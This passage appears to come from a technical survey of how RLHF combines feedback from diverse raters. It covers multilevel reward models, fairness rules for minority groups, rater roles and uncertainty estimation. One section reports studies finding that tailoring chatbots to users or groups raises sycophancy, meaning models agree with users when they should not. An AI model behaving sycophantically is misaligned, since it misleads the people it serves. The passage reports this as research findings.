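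$$r_i(x,y) = r_0(x,y) + \Big(\sum_a u_{g_a(i)} + v_i\Big)\cdot \phi(x,y)$$

Here $r_0$ is a shared score from a neural network and $\phi$ is a short list of features. The weights $u_{g_a(i)}$ describe how the rater's group on attribute $a$ responds to each feature, and $v_i$ describes the rater's individual deviation. The developer would estimate everything together, with partial pooling for the group and individual weights. Training $r_0$ on the pooled votes first and adding the groups later would be a mistake, because $r_0$ would reflect the preferences of the overrepresented groups and partial pooling would pull small groups toward them.

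The developer would next predict, for each population cell $c$, the chance $P_c$ that a person in it prefers answer A to answer B, and average these predictions by the cells' population sizes:

$$P_{\text{pop}}(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sum_c \frac{N_c}{N}\, P_c(A \text{ preferred to } B)$$

An invented version of the mourning example, with cells for religion and age, illustrates the calculation. The score gap is the practical reply's score minus the religious reply's. Each cell's gap is the sum of a shared gap of 0.7, a religion effect (+0.6 for people without a religion, −1.2 for religious people) and an age effect (+0.3 for younger people, −0.3 for older people). The example omits individual deviations to keep the arithmetic short.

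| Cell | Share of pool | Share of population | Score gap | Chance of choosing the practical reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not religious, younger | 60% | 30% | 1.6 | 83% |
| Not religious, older | 20% | 20% | 1.0 | 73% |
| Religious, younger | 15% | 20% | −0.2 | 45% |
| Religious, older | 5% | 30% | −0.8 | 31% |

The practical reply would win 73 percent of comparisons in the pool and 58 percent in the population. With 1,000 raters, only 50 would be both religious and older. To estimate that group's preferences, the model would also use votes from the other 150 religious raters and the other 200 older ones. Simple weighting would instead multiply the 50 raters' votes, and their errors, by six.

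To train a chatbot, the developer could fit a single score to the predicted population votes on many pairs of answers. This score would rank answers by their Borda count in the target population instead of in the pool. The combining rule would stay the same, so with the same starting model and $\tau$ as in the original mourning example, the chatbot would still offer the practical reply in 96 percent of conversations. Because the model also produces a score for each cell, the developer could use a different rule without collecting new data.

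The most closely related published method in training corrects for how individual raters use a rating scale. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) trained a shared reward model on PRISM, then gave each of 1,394 raters a personal baseline and slope to convert the model's scores into that rater's points. Partial pooling pulls each rater's baseline and slope toward the average. With one conversion for everyone, the typical error in predicting a rater's scores was 25.5 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Personal conversions reduced it to 23.7 without pooling and 23.3 with pooling.

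Raj's method has no poststratification step. It leaves the order of the answers almost unchanged, because a higher score still means a higher rating for nearly every rater. It predicted the preferred answer in 68.3 percent of pairs both before and after the correction. Raj also tested whether six attributes, including age, education and politics, could replace the personal corrections. Only gender had a reliable effect, and it explained 1.8 percent of the variation in baselines. In an MRP reward model, the individual term $v_i$ might therefore matter more than all the group terms. Each cell's prediction would then have to average over the range of individuals in it, for the same reason that HUMAINE's probabilities depend on when the averaging happens.

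The design would also depend heavily on choosing the right features and attributes. *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data* (2021) notes that MRP relies only on its regression, so any preference the regression misses will bias the estimate. It describes weighting the sample first, then using a regression to correct the remaining bias. A developer could do the same by comparing the reward model's predictions with actual votes in each cell and applying the weights to the errors.

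Zhang, Milli and colleagues have collected data that could support a first test, because their paid raters and their nationally representative YouGov survey cover the same five countries. A researcher could train an ordinary reward model, a weighted one and an MRP one on the paid raters' comparisons, then see which best predicts the choices in the YouGov survey, both for each country as a whole and for smaller groups within it.

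## Ways to represent minority groups

Even with a reward model that predicts what each group wants, the developer still has to decide what the chatbot should say when groups want different things. Many people would say that minorities deserve fair representation, which can mean several things. The chatbot's answer to the same prompt can depend on which meaning the developer chooses.

### Four meanings that conflict

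Suppose four groups value three possible answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives each group's average satisfaction if a lottery picks the answer.

| Group's share | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Proportional lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.73 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Everyone, on average | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
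| Worst-off group | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The chatbot gives A if it picks the answer that the most people rank first, since A is the favorite of 40 percent. It gives B if it picks the answer with the highest average value. If it picks the answer with the best result for the worst-off group, it gives C, the only answer that every group values at 0.4 or more. A proportional lottery gives each answer as often as people rank it first, so A appears in 40 percent of conversations and B and C in 30 percent each.

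Ordinary RLHF would choose B here. If raters always vote for the answer they prefer, B beats A by 60 to 40 and C by 70 to 30, so B has the highest Borda count. For averaging to choose C, a developer would have to give the 10 percent group a weight of about 44 percent, more than four times its share.

In the table, the lottery's average is well below B's, and the worst-off group gains only 0.05. But the lottery gives each group influence in proportion to its size. It also gives raters no reason to lie, because a rater's stated favorite matters only if the lottery draws that rater, and in that case the rater does best by naming their true favorite. Wojtowicz and colleagues therefore use it as their main example of a rule that resists strategic voting.

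Gopinadh and colleagues instead define fairness by procedure, meaning that the way a developer builds the training objective should not systematically disadvantage any group. This definition rules out treating a minority's votes as noise, but it doesn't determine whether to choose A, B, C or the lottery. The 10 percent group is the worst off under all of them except C. One could attribute this to the rule or to the fact that none of the answers suits this group well.

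### Training for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, aims for the best result for the worst-off group. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, describe the method and propose a successor. The developer sorts raters into groups, trains a separate reward model $r_u$ for each group $u$, and then trains the chatbot on

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \Big\{ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \Big\}$$

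During training, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the chatbot to raise that score. The chatbot can end up giving a mixture of answers. In the four-group example, with no limit on drift, it would give C 85 percent of the time, B 12 percent and A 3 percent. Every group then averages at least 0.45, slightly better than the minimum of 0.4 from always giving C.

Shirali and colleagues' theorem implies that votes alone can't determine how satisfaction compares between groups. Adding 0.5 to the value the 10 percent group places on every answer changes no votes, but it makes B the best answer for the worst-off group. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a restricted form for the scores. This assumption makes the comparison well defined, but it is a convention and doesn't measure who is worse off.

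Separate reward models also leave small groups with too little data. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated an early MaxMin experiment on movie reviews, the minority had to supply about 20 percent of the data before it did nearly as well as the majority.

Their own method, SharedRep-RLHF, lets the groups share what they have in common. It computes group $u$'s score as

$$r_u(x,y) = \phi(x,y) \cdot B\,w_u$$

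Here $\phi$ is a language model's numerical summary of the prompt and answer, $B$ turns it into a short list of traits, and $w_u$ is how much weight the group gives each trait. Everyone's votes help estimate $B$, so a small group's votes are needed mainly to estimate its few weights. Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the whole dataset's size, even for the smallest group. This seems too optimistic, since only a group's own votes carry information about its weights. If a group had made only five comparisons, its weights would remain poorly estimated however many votes other groups cast.

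They tested both methods with simulated raters and small language models. For movie reviews, the majority wanted short texts, while the minority cared mostly that the texts were positive. For school mathematics, the majority cared mostly about brevity, while the minority wanted explanations that used guiding questions. The table gives the minority's average score.

| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
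|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

A chatbot trained on the groups' true scores would reach 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics. Sharing helped most when the minority was small. On mathematics, MaxMin did better than sharing once the minority reached 15 percent, perhaps because the minority then had enough votes of its own and sharing pulled its estimate toward the majority, as partial pooling does. MaxMin dropped from 0.24 to 0.14 as the minority grew from 1 to 5 percent. A shortage of data can't easily explain this drop, which suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs.

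The algorithm also has to identify the worst-off group. In Mukherjee and colleagues' analysis, the amount of data sufficient for this can grow with the inverse fourth power of the gap between that group and the next worst-off, so halving the gap can multiply the amount by sixteen. They measure the gap by how varied each group's ideal answers would be.

### Proportional shares without group labels

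MaxMin and SharedRep require knowing which group each rater belongs to. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to approximate the proportional lottery from anonymous comparisons. They define a group as everyone who shares a favorite answer.

Comparisons can't reveal the exact size of these groups. Suppose half of one population ranks the answers A-B-C and the other half C-B-A. In another population, half rank them B-A-C and half C-A-B. Every pairwise vote is a tie in both populations, yet B is nobody's favorite in the first and the favorite of half the people in the second.

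Comparisons do set an upper limit. If 60 percent of people prefer B to A, then A can be the favorite of at most 40 percent. For each answer $y_i$, the method finds this limit from its worst head-to-head result, then makes the answer's probability proportional to it:

$$u_i = \min_{j \neq i} P(y_i \text{ preferred to } y_j), \qquad \pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

In the four-group example, the limits are 0.4 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for C, which give probabilities of 31, 46 and 23 percent. The true proportional shares are 40, 30 and 30 percent, so the method favors B, the compromise answer. Kim and colleagues prove that every answer gets at least its proportional share divided by the sum of the limits. The sum here is 1.3, so A and C are guaranteed at least 77 percent of their shares. A developer can calculate this guarantee from the votes.

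The guarantee weakens as the number of answers grows. With $M$ possible answers, no method that uses only pairwise votes can guarantee every group more than $2/M$ of its share in all populations. This limit is two thirds of a group's share with three answers and 2 percent with a hundred. A chatbot can write a huge number of replies, so the guarantee would be useful only for choosing among a few broad kinds of answer, such as practical and religious ones.

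The method doesn't prevent strategic voting, but it limits how much voters can gain from it. If everyone whose favorite is C pretended to rank B last, C's probability would rise from 23 to 30 percent, the most this group can achieve under Kim and colleagues' bound.

Proportional shares also conflict with majority rule. B beats both rivals head to head, and many people think such an answer should always win. No rule can guarantee both that and proportional shares, so Kim and colleagues add a parameter that shifts the result gradually from one to the other.

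One test compared the proportional method with RLHF and Nash learning, using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. People preferred RLHF's recommendations to a random movie about 78 percent of the time and Nash learning's about 77 percent, but both methods never recommended some people's favorites. People preferred the proportional method's recommendations only 60 percent of the time, but it gave every movie at least 49 percent of its fair share.

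The results were weaker with a language model of 3 billion parameters. When the prompts asked for a favorite color, the worst-served color got 9 percent of its share, compared with almost nothing under DPO. When groups wanted different levels of expertise, the worst-served group got 14 percent of its share, barely more than the 13 percent under DPO. When groups wanted different styles, it got 50 percent, compared with 38 percent under DPO. GPT-4.1 both simulated the expertise and style votes and classified the trained model's answers, so its errors may have hidden part of the effect.

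### Lotteries over AI models

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, use lotteries to choose among finished AI models, as a leaderboard does. An ordinary maximal lottery does little for minorities, so their robust version protects against changes in the mix of users. The analyst sets a number $\rho$, the fraction of the total weight that could move from some groups to others, and finds the lottery with the best win rate in the worst case:

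$$\max_{p}\; \min_{w:\, \frac{1}{2}\|w - w_0\|_1 \le \rho}\; \min_{a}\; \sum_k w_k \Pr\nolimits_k(p \text{ beats } a)$$

Here $w_0$ contains the groups' current shares, $w$ is a possible new mix, and $a$ is any rival model. The problem is a linear program, so a computer can solve it quickly, and the analyst can add conditions such as a limit on cost.

If A, B and C are models, the robust lottery picks B when $\rho$ is at most 0.1, because moving 10 percent of the weight to A's supporters only makes A tie with B. At $\rho = 1$, the worst case could put all the weight on any one group, so the groups' sizes no longer matter and the lottery picks each model with probability one third. Its worst win rate is 17 percent, compared with zero for always choosing B, because the 40 percent group never prefers B to A.

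Khalaf and colleagues applied the method to votes from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, and grouped voters by the language of their prompts. The ordinary lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro. At full strength, the robust lottery divided its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. Increasing $\rho$ raised the worst-served group's win rate on held-out votes and modestly lowered the win rates of the best-served groups. They found the same pattern for ethnic groups in the HUMAINE data.

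For the five pairs of models that language groups disagreed about most, two groups drawn at random preferred different models 42 to 47 percent of the time. A lottery is an odd way to handle this disagreement, because a Polish speaker who is assigned a model with poor Polish gets no benefit from having had a fair chance of a better one. The short list of models may be more useful than the lottery's probabilities, because a company could offer all of the models or match each user's language to a suitable one.

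### A shared space of preferences, then a vote

Low-rank reward models, such as the one that Barreto and colleagues tested, extend the idea behind SharedRep from groups to individuals. Everyone shares a small number $K$ of basic scoring functions, $V$, and rater $n$'s own weights, $w_n$, turn them into a personal score for an answer:

$$R_n(y) = w_n \cdot V(y)$$

Raters with similar weights have similar preferences, so groups appear as clusters in this space and nobody has to define them in advance. Describing a new rater takes only $K$ numbers, and *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* cites evidence that ten comparisons can be enough to estimate them.

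That proposal combines feedback after training. The chatbot writes several candidate replies, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The developer can see how each juror voted and can change the jury or the rule without retraining. As values change, the developer can add new people to the jury after collecting a few votes from them.

The outcome still depends on the voting rule. If the jury mirrored the four-group example, a plurality vote would choose A, while Borda and Copeland would choose B. Under instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the answer with the fewest first choices, B and C would tie for last place, and whichever survived the tie would beat A.

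*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* demonstrates this with simulated jurors. Their weights on six moral values, such as care and authority, follow hand-made profiles of the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. After 20 comparisons per juror, the fitted models ranked pairs of new answers correctly 86 to 91 percent of the time.

Each jury of 30 then had ten jurors from each of the three centuries. On questions about gender equality and marriage, plurality and instant runoff most often chose the 16th-century jurors' favorite, while Borda and Copeland most often chose the 20th-century jurors' favorite. The 16th-century jurors agreed with each other much more than the other jurors did. Rules that depend on first choices can thus favor a united minority over a larger but divided majority. The results also depended on which jurors were drawn. Across 200 random juries, the most frequent winners on these two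 questions won only 41 to 80 percent of the time.

The experiment gave the reward models the six values in advance. A real system would have to learn its basic scoring functions from votes, most of which come from larger groups. If a small group wants something that none of these functions captures, no weighting of them can represent it.

### Tailoring answers to each user

All these methods produce one policy for everyone. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues against this because a merged score describes an average user who may not exist. In the four-group example, giving each group its favorite answer raises average satisfaction from 0.71 with B to 0.92, and the worst-off group gets 0.5. Gârbacea also cites results on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text, where personalized models did 15 to 30 percent better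 than non-personalized ones.

Critics reply that billions of chatbots that behave differently would be hard to audit, and that a system that knows a lot about its user could manipulate them more easily. Gârbacea responds by proposing limits on personalization. Style, tone, length and level of expertise can vary freely. Political and other value-laden topics need safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has inferred about them. Factual accuracy, safety information and the refusal to produce content that harms other people should be the same for everyone.

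Personalization within limits still requires a rule for combining feedback, because some decisions must be made once for a whole group. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* mentions AI systems that moderate online communities and inform decisions about organ exchange. A forum either deletes a comment or keeps it, and a kidney can go to only one patient. The limits on personalization must also be set for the whole group, and the studies of safety ratings found that people disagree about what is harmful.

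Tailoring a chatbot to its user can also make it more sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measured how often 14 models agreed with users when they should not have. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised this rate in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. Conversations that revealed the user's character without a profile raised it by about 2 points. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also found more agreement when models had a memory profile of the user, with exceptions including Llama 4 Scout.

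Those studies gave the model information about the user. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, tested whether training a model on a group's opinions changes its behavior even when the model has no information about the user. They adapted four small models to each of 13 American groups, such as Democrats, women and people with low incomes, using the most common answers to Pew survey questions. They then measured seven kinds of sycophancy on prompts that did not indicate the user's group.

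DPO brought every group's model closer to that group's opinions, but by different amounts. The Democrats' model started closer to its group than the Republicans' model did, improved more, and ended with about twice the lead. The women's model improved about three times as much as the men's and overtook it. The models were still far from representing their groups. On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, a model picked its own group's answer 41 percent of the time, up from 29 percent before training.

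Sycophancy rose on some measures and fell on others. Models trained on Democrats' answers generally affirmed users more warmly, and models trained on Republicans' answers less warmly. Yet the Democrat-trained models were also less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user challenged it. An average over all seven measures would hide much of this, because increases and decreases cancel. Zhao and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. They also note that a warmer reply may reflect values the model learned from a group's answers rather than sycophancy.

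Tailoring a model to a group also repeats the original problem within that group. Zhao and colleagues kept only each group's most common answer, so a large minority within a group had no influence on the model meant to represent them.

### What the raters are for

The right way to represent a minority depends on why a developer asks people for their judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may be an extension of the designers, applying the designers' standards to more answers than the designers have time to judge. They may provide evidence about facts or about what the public thinks. Or they may have the authority to decide, like members of a small legislature, because they represent the people affected.

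These roles imply different reasons for including the 10 percent group in the example, and different weights for it.

| Role of the raters | Reason to include the group | Weight of its judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | None, unless the designers want it | Whatever the designers choose |
| Evidence about facts | Members may notice harms that others miss | Depends on what they know, not on their numbers |
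| Evidence about public opinion | Leaving them out biases the estimate | 10 percent |
| Authority | They have a claim to take part in the decision | 10 percent to begin with, possibly more |

OpenAI's work on InstructGPT in 2022 is Coyne's clearest example of extension. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and when hiring raters, one of their criteria was whether a candidate agreed with them at least 75 percent of the time. A demographically representative pool of raters would have served no purpose in that design. Anthropic's early research, by contrast, let crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which treated the workers' judgments as evidence.

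Raters' roles also affect how a developer should combine their votes. If raters are evidence about public opinion, reducing a 62 to 38 split to a win for the majority loses information. If they have authority, majority rule is a natural starting point. Coyne adds that majority rule is easier to defend when people vote on many issues, because those who lose one vote can win another. This defense fails for a group that loses every time, so some theorists want such groups to have more influence than their numbers would give them.

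Confusing the roles can mislead the public. A company might say that its chatbot reflects the judgment of ordinary people while dismissing raters who disagree with its staff. The company would then seem to share responsibility for the chatbot's behavior even though it still controlled that behavior.

Coyne recommends collecting judgments separately for different questions. Designers could decide the chatbot's tone, people with relevant knowledge could check a medication dose, and a representative group could decide whether the chatbot should take a position on a disputed political question. This seems sensible, but as Coyne acknowledges, it leaves open what to do when the judgments conflict. For example, a reply can be accurate and still offend many people.

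### Small, split and harmful groups

Three extreme cases show how differently the rules treat minorities. The first adds a very small group, 1 percent of people, who value a new answer, D, at 1 and everything else at 0. Everyone else values D at 0. In the second, a group splits over two versions of answer A. Half of A's supporters value one version at 1 and the other at 0.9, the other half have the reverse preference, and everyone else values both versions equally. In the third, a group has a harmful preference. The 10 percent group's favorite is a new answer that insults the 20 percent group. The 10 percent group values it at 1, and everyone else values it at 0.

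The table shows how often each rule would give these answers, assuming people always vote for what they prefer and nothing limits drift from the starting model.

| Rule | D, for the 1% group | A before the split | Both versions of A after the split | The insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most first choices | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Highest average | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Best for the worst-off group | 31% | 3% | 3% | 31% |
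| Proportional lottery | 1% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Proportional learning from comparisons | 0.8% | 31% | 47% | 7% |
| Robust lottery at full strength | 25% | 33% | 50% | 25% |

MaxMin gives a group of 1 percent almost a third of all conversations. Unless the developer collects extra ratings from this group, it is also the one whose wishes the developer knows least about. Under the proportional lottery, members would see D, the reply they want, in only one conversation out of a hundred. Personalization suits this group best, because a chatbot that can recognize its members can give D to them and to nobody else.

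Splitting a group's preferred answer into near-copies hurts the group most when only first choices count. Each version of A has 20 percent support, so both fall behind B and C. Under proportional learning, splitting instead increases the group's share. Each version still loses to B by only 60 to 40, so each keeps the old limit of 0.4, and the two together get 47 percent. A developer would therefore have to merge near-copies before using proportional learning.

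The robust lottery's figure rises to 50 percent only if the developer records the two halves as separate groups. Otherwise, it stays at 33 percent. Khalaf and colleagues prove that adding copies of a model has no effect, but their proof covers only copies that are never better than the original. Here, each version is better for half of A's supporters.

If a developer gives every group equal weight, the result can depend on how they divide raters into groups. In the original example, B has the highest average, at 0.625 against 0.575 for C. But if the developer lists the men and women of the 10 percent group separately, C wins by 0.56 to 0.54, even though those men and women want exactly the same things.

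None of the rules accounts for harm. Averaging rejects the insult only because few people want it. If everyone outside the 20 percent group valued it at 0.9, its average would be 0.72 and it would narrowly beat B. MaxMin would use the insult in 19 percent of conversations even if the insulted group valued it at −1, because better answers in the rest would make up for it on average. Unlimited personalization would give the insult to everyone who wants it.

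A developer therefore has to exclude harmful answers before applying any of these rules, as Gârbacea's limits would. But a majority could use the same power to exclude whatever it dislikes, such as religious consolation. Gârbacea's test is whether an answer affects people other than the user who receives it, so consolation for someone in mourning would clearly be allowed. Where the effect is uncertain, Coyne's account of evidence suggests asking the people who would suffer it. The 20 percent group's judgment about whether the insult does harm should count for more than its share of the population.

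## Measuring uncertainty in combined feedback

The rules for representing minorities all depend on what each group wants. A developer has to estimate this from a limited number of votes, and the estimate is likely to be least accurate for the smallest groups.

### Too little data or real disagreement

Suppose 62 of 100 raters choose the practical reply to someone in mourning. The true share in the population could easily be 55 or 70 percent, and asking more people would narrow that range. But even a developer who knew the exact share couldn't tell what the next person would choose. In the standard terms, used in *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classification, more data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, where no amount of data raises prediction accuracy above 50 percent.

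Unlike a coin toss, a rater's vote can become more predictable as a developer learns more about the rater. *JUCAL* notes that measuring something new about each case can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. In the mourning example, knowing a rater's preference group removes about 43 percent of the variance in votes, so some of the apparent randomness in pooled votes comes from not knowing who is voting.

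A fitted score doesn't show which kind of uncertainty it reflects. Two answers can have the same score for very different reasons.

| Reason for the zero gap | Votes for A and B | Same rater makes the same choice twice | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 200 and 200 | 50% of the time | −0.20 to 0.20 |
| Half always choose A, half always choose B | 200 and 200 | Always | −0.28 to 0.28 |
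| Almost no data | 2 and 2 | Unknown | −1.96 to 1.96 |

The indifferent and divided populations each have 200 raters who vote twice. The interval is wider for the divided population because a person's second vote there adds no information. With only one vote from each of four people, A's true win rate could be anywhere from 12 to 88 percent. If nobody has compared the two answers, the gap depends entirely on how the reward model generalizes from other texts.

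More raters are needed only when the uncertainty comes from a lack of data, but the score alone doesn't show when that is the case. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between scores.

Some methods measure uncertainty from disagreement separately from uncertainty due to too little data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) trains several networks and treats the spread between their outputs as a sign of too little data. It measures disagreement by the spread between annotators' ratings. It then uses both to adjust a single score, so the final score doesn't show which one caused the adjustment. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) tests how a reward model responds to both kinds of uncertainty, using reversed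 votes for disagreement and unfamiliar texts for lack of data. As in the robot experiment, reversed votes don't represent preference groups.

### Many votes from one person

The usual formulas for margins of error assume that every vote is independent, but votes by the same person are correlated because people have lasting tastes. Someone who likes short answers will tend to choose the shorter one, so their tenth vote adds little information to the first nine.

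Survey statisticians describe this with a correlation $\rho$. It is 0 if one person's votes are no more alike than two strangers' votes, and 1 if each person always votes the same way. If raters make $m$ comparisons each and $n$ in total, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

A developer can estimate $\rho$ by giving each rater several similar comparisons. In the mourning example, one person would make the same choice twice 73 percent of the time, while two people drawn at random would agree 53 percent of the time. The difference is 20 points out of a possible 47, so $\rho$ is about 0.43. Because preference groups make each rater's votes correlated, 1,000 votes from 50 people making 20 such comparisons each would be worth about 110 independent ones.

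The correlation should be lower when the prompts have little in common, as in PRISM. The DemPO sortition experiment used 57,750 pairs from 1,394 PRISM raters, about 41 each. If the correlation is 0.1, these pairs are equivalent to about 11,450 independent pairs. A margin of error that ignored the correlation would then be less than half as wide as it should be. The effective number of pairs would be about 31,900 with a correlation of 0.02 and 4,400 with a correlation of 0.3. The true value is unknown, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) notes that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators.

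The way researchers build the pairs adds to the problem. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) turns each PRISM rater's scores into every possible pair of answers with unequal scores. A rater who gives four answers four different scores supplies six pairs, but three of them follow from the others, because if A is above B and B is above C, A must be above C.

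Collecting more pairs from the same people soon adds little. With a correlation of 0.1, doubling the comparisons per rater would raise DemPO's effective number from 11,450 to only about 12,600, and no number of comparisons per rater could raise it above 13,940. Doubling the number of raters would double the effective number. HUMAINE largely avoids this problem because it has roughly one overall choice per participant.

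*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) shows how much the assumption of independence can matter. Three people rated eight AI systems on the same 290 items, producing nearly 7,000 ratings. If every rating counts as independent, the differences between systems are about 19 times as large as chance variation would produce. But the three raters disagreed about which systems were better. An analysis that treats them as a sample of possible raters has to compare the differences between systems with how much those differences vary from rater to rater. The ratio then falls to 0.59, which gives no evidence that the systems differ. With only three raters, even this many ratings provide very little information about how other people would rate the systems.

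Different raters' votes can also be correlated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions may shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. They have not yet tested this, but if it is true, checking whether raters agree would not reveal the bias, because they would all share it. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives a formula for how many more judgments are needed when judgments are correlated. With a correlation of only 0.001 between all judgments, matching 500 independent judgments takes about 1,000, and no number of judgments can match 1,000 independent ones. The same paper found that correlation between judgments of the same prompt hardly matters in data from the chatbot comparison site Arena, where users rarely repeat a prompt. That result doesn't cover correlation between judgments by the same rater.

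Asking an AI judge the same question repeatedly adds even less information. According to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on the VerifyBench benchmark. DemPO's five repeated rankings by GPT-5.2 may therefore have added little to a single ranking.

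### Margins of error for a panel

When each person has a settled opinion on a question, precision depends on the number of people, not on how many times each person votes. The table shows the 95 percent margin of error for an even split, for a random panel and for a group that makes up a tenth of the panel.

| Panel size | Margin for the whole panel | Margin for a tenth of the panel |
|---|---|---|
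| 145 | 8 points | 26 points |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 10 points |
| 3,840 | 1.6 points | 5 points |

If a group makes up a tenth of DemPO's 145-member panel and splits evenly on a question, the true share in that group could be anywhere from 24 to 76 percent. Quotas reduce the margin of error only if they are based on attributes that predict people's answers. A panel of 145 with quotas for the four preference groups in the mourning example would have a margin of 6 points instead of 8. Quotas based on attributes that explain 1 percent of the variance in answers would hardly change the 8-point margin.

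A developer who compares two models against human ratings also has to choose between more items and more raters per item. Pandita and Homan (2026), in *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, simulated this choice using five datasets. The best split depended mainly on the measure of success. For toxicity ratings, a test that used only the majority's answer needed 2,500 ratings and worked best with one rater per item. A test that compared the full distribution of answers needed 1,000 ratings and worked best with 120 raters per item. Pandita and Homan recommend more than ten raters per item in many cases. Their simulation treats answers to different items as independent, so it may understate how many people a developer needs when the same raters judge many items.

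### Confidence intervals for a reward

A reward model needs an interval for each answer's score, including answers that nobody has rated. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, developed a method that also allows some raters to be more reliable than others. A rater with attributes $x$ prefers answer A to answer B with probability

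$$\sigma\big(s(x)\,[r(A) - r(B)]\big), \qquad r(y) = \theta\cdot\phi(y), \qquad s(x) = \psi_0(x) + \gamma\cdot\psi(x)$$

Here $r$ is a shared score computed from a language model's numerical summary $\phi$ of the prompt and answer. The reliability $s$ depends on attributes such as age and education. The data determine the weights $\theta$ and $\gamma$. The term $\psi_0$ has a fixed weight of 1, because otherwise doubling all the scores and halving all the reliabilities would leave every probability unchanged.

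Estimating the scores is a standard convex problem if the reliabilities are fixed, and so is estimating the reliabilities if the scores are fixed. Estimating both together is harder, because the problem may no longer be convex. The algorithm therefore adjusts $\theta$ slightly, then $\gamma$, and repeats. Liu, Lu and Sun proved that it approaches the true values if it starts close enough to them and has enough data. The 95 percent interval for an answer's score is then

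$$\hat r(y) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\phi(y)^{\top} S\, \phi(y)}{n}}$$

The matrix $S$ measures how precisely the data determine $\theta$, accounting for the reliabilities also being estimates. An answer's score gets a wide interval if the answer's features are unlike those in the comparisons. In simulations, the intervals contained the true score 92 to 94 percent of the time with 200 comparisons and about 95 percent of the time with 600.

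Liu, Lu and Sun then fitted the model to 42,306 pairs from PRISM and used it to compare answers by two older chatbots, Zephyr and Dolly. On a request to write a film review, Zephyr scored 0.494 and Dolly 0.472, but the interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18, so they recorded a tie. A developer who had only the scores would have counted this as a win for Zephyr.

However, the interval for a difference may be too wide. The calculation adds the variances of the two scores as if their errors were independent, on the grounds that the answers came from different chatbots. But both scores use the same estimated weights, so similar answers have similar errors, which mostly cancel in the difference. If each score had a standard error of 0.4 and the errors had a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference would be 0.18 instead of 0.57.

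Correlation within raters has the opposite effect and makes the reported intervals too narrow. The method treats all the PRISM pairs as independent, although they came from about 1,500 people. With a within-rater correlation of 0.1, the intervals for the reliability weights should be nearly twice as wide. Liu, Lu and Sun report that fluent English speakers are more reliable by 0.009, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.014, but the wider interval would run from about 0 to 0.018. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues say that valid inference is still a largely open problem when votes are dependent, collected adaptively and cast by varied raters.

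### Choosing answers by the lower bound

Intervals can also help a chatbot choose among several replies. The usual method, best-of-N sampling, picks the reply with the highest score, which may be high only because of an error. Liu, Lu and Sun instead pick the reply with the highest lower bound. If one reply scores 1.0 plus or minus 0.6 and another scores 0.9 plus or minus 0.2, the lower bounds are 0.4 and 0.7, so the chatbot gives the second reply.

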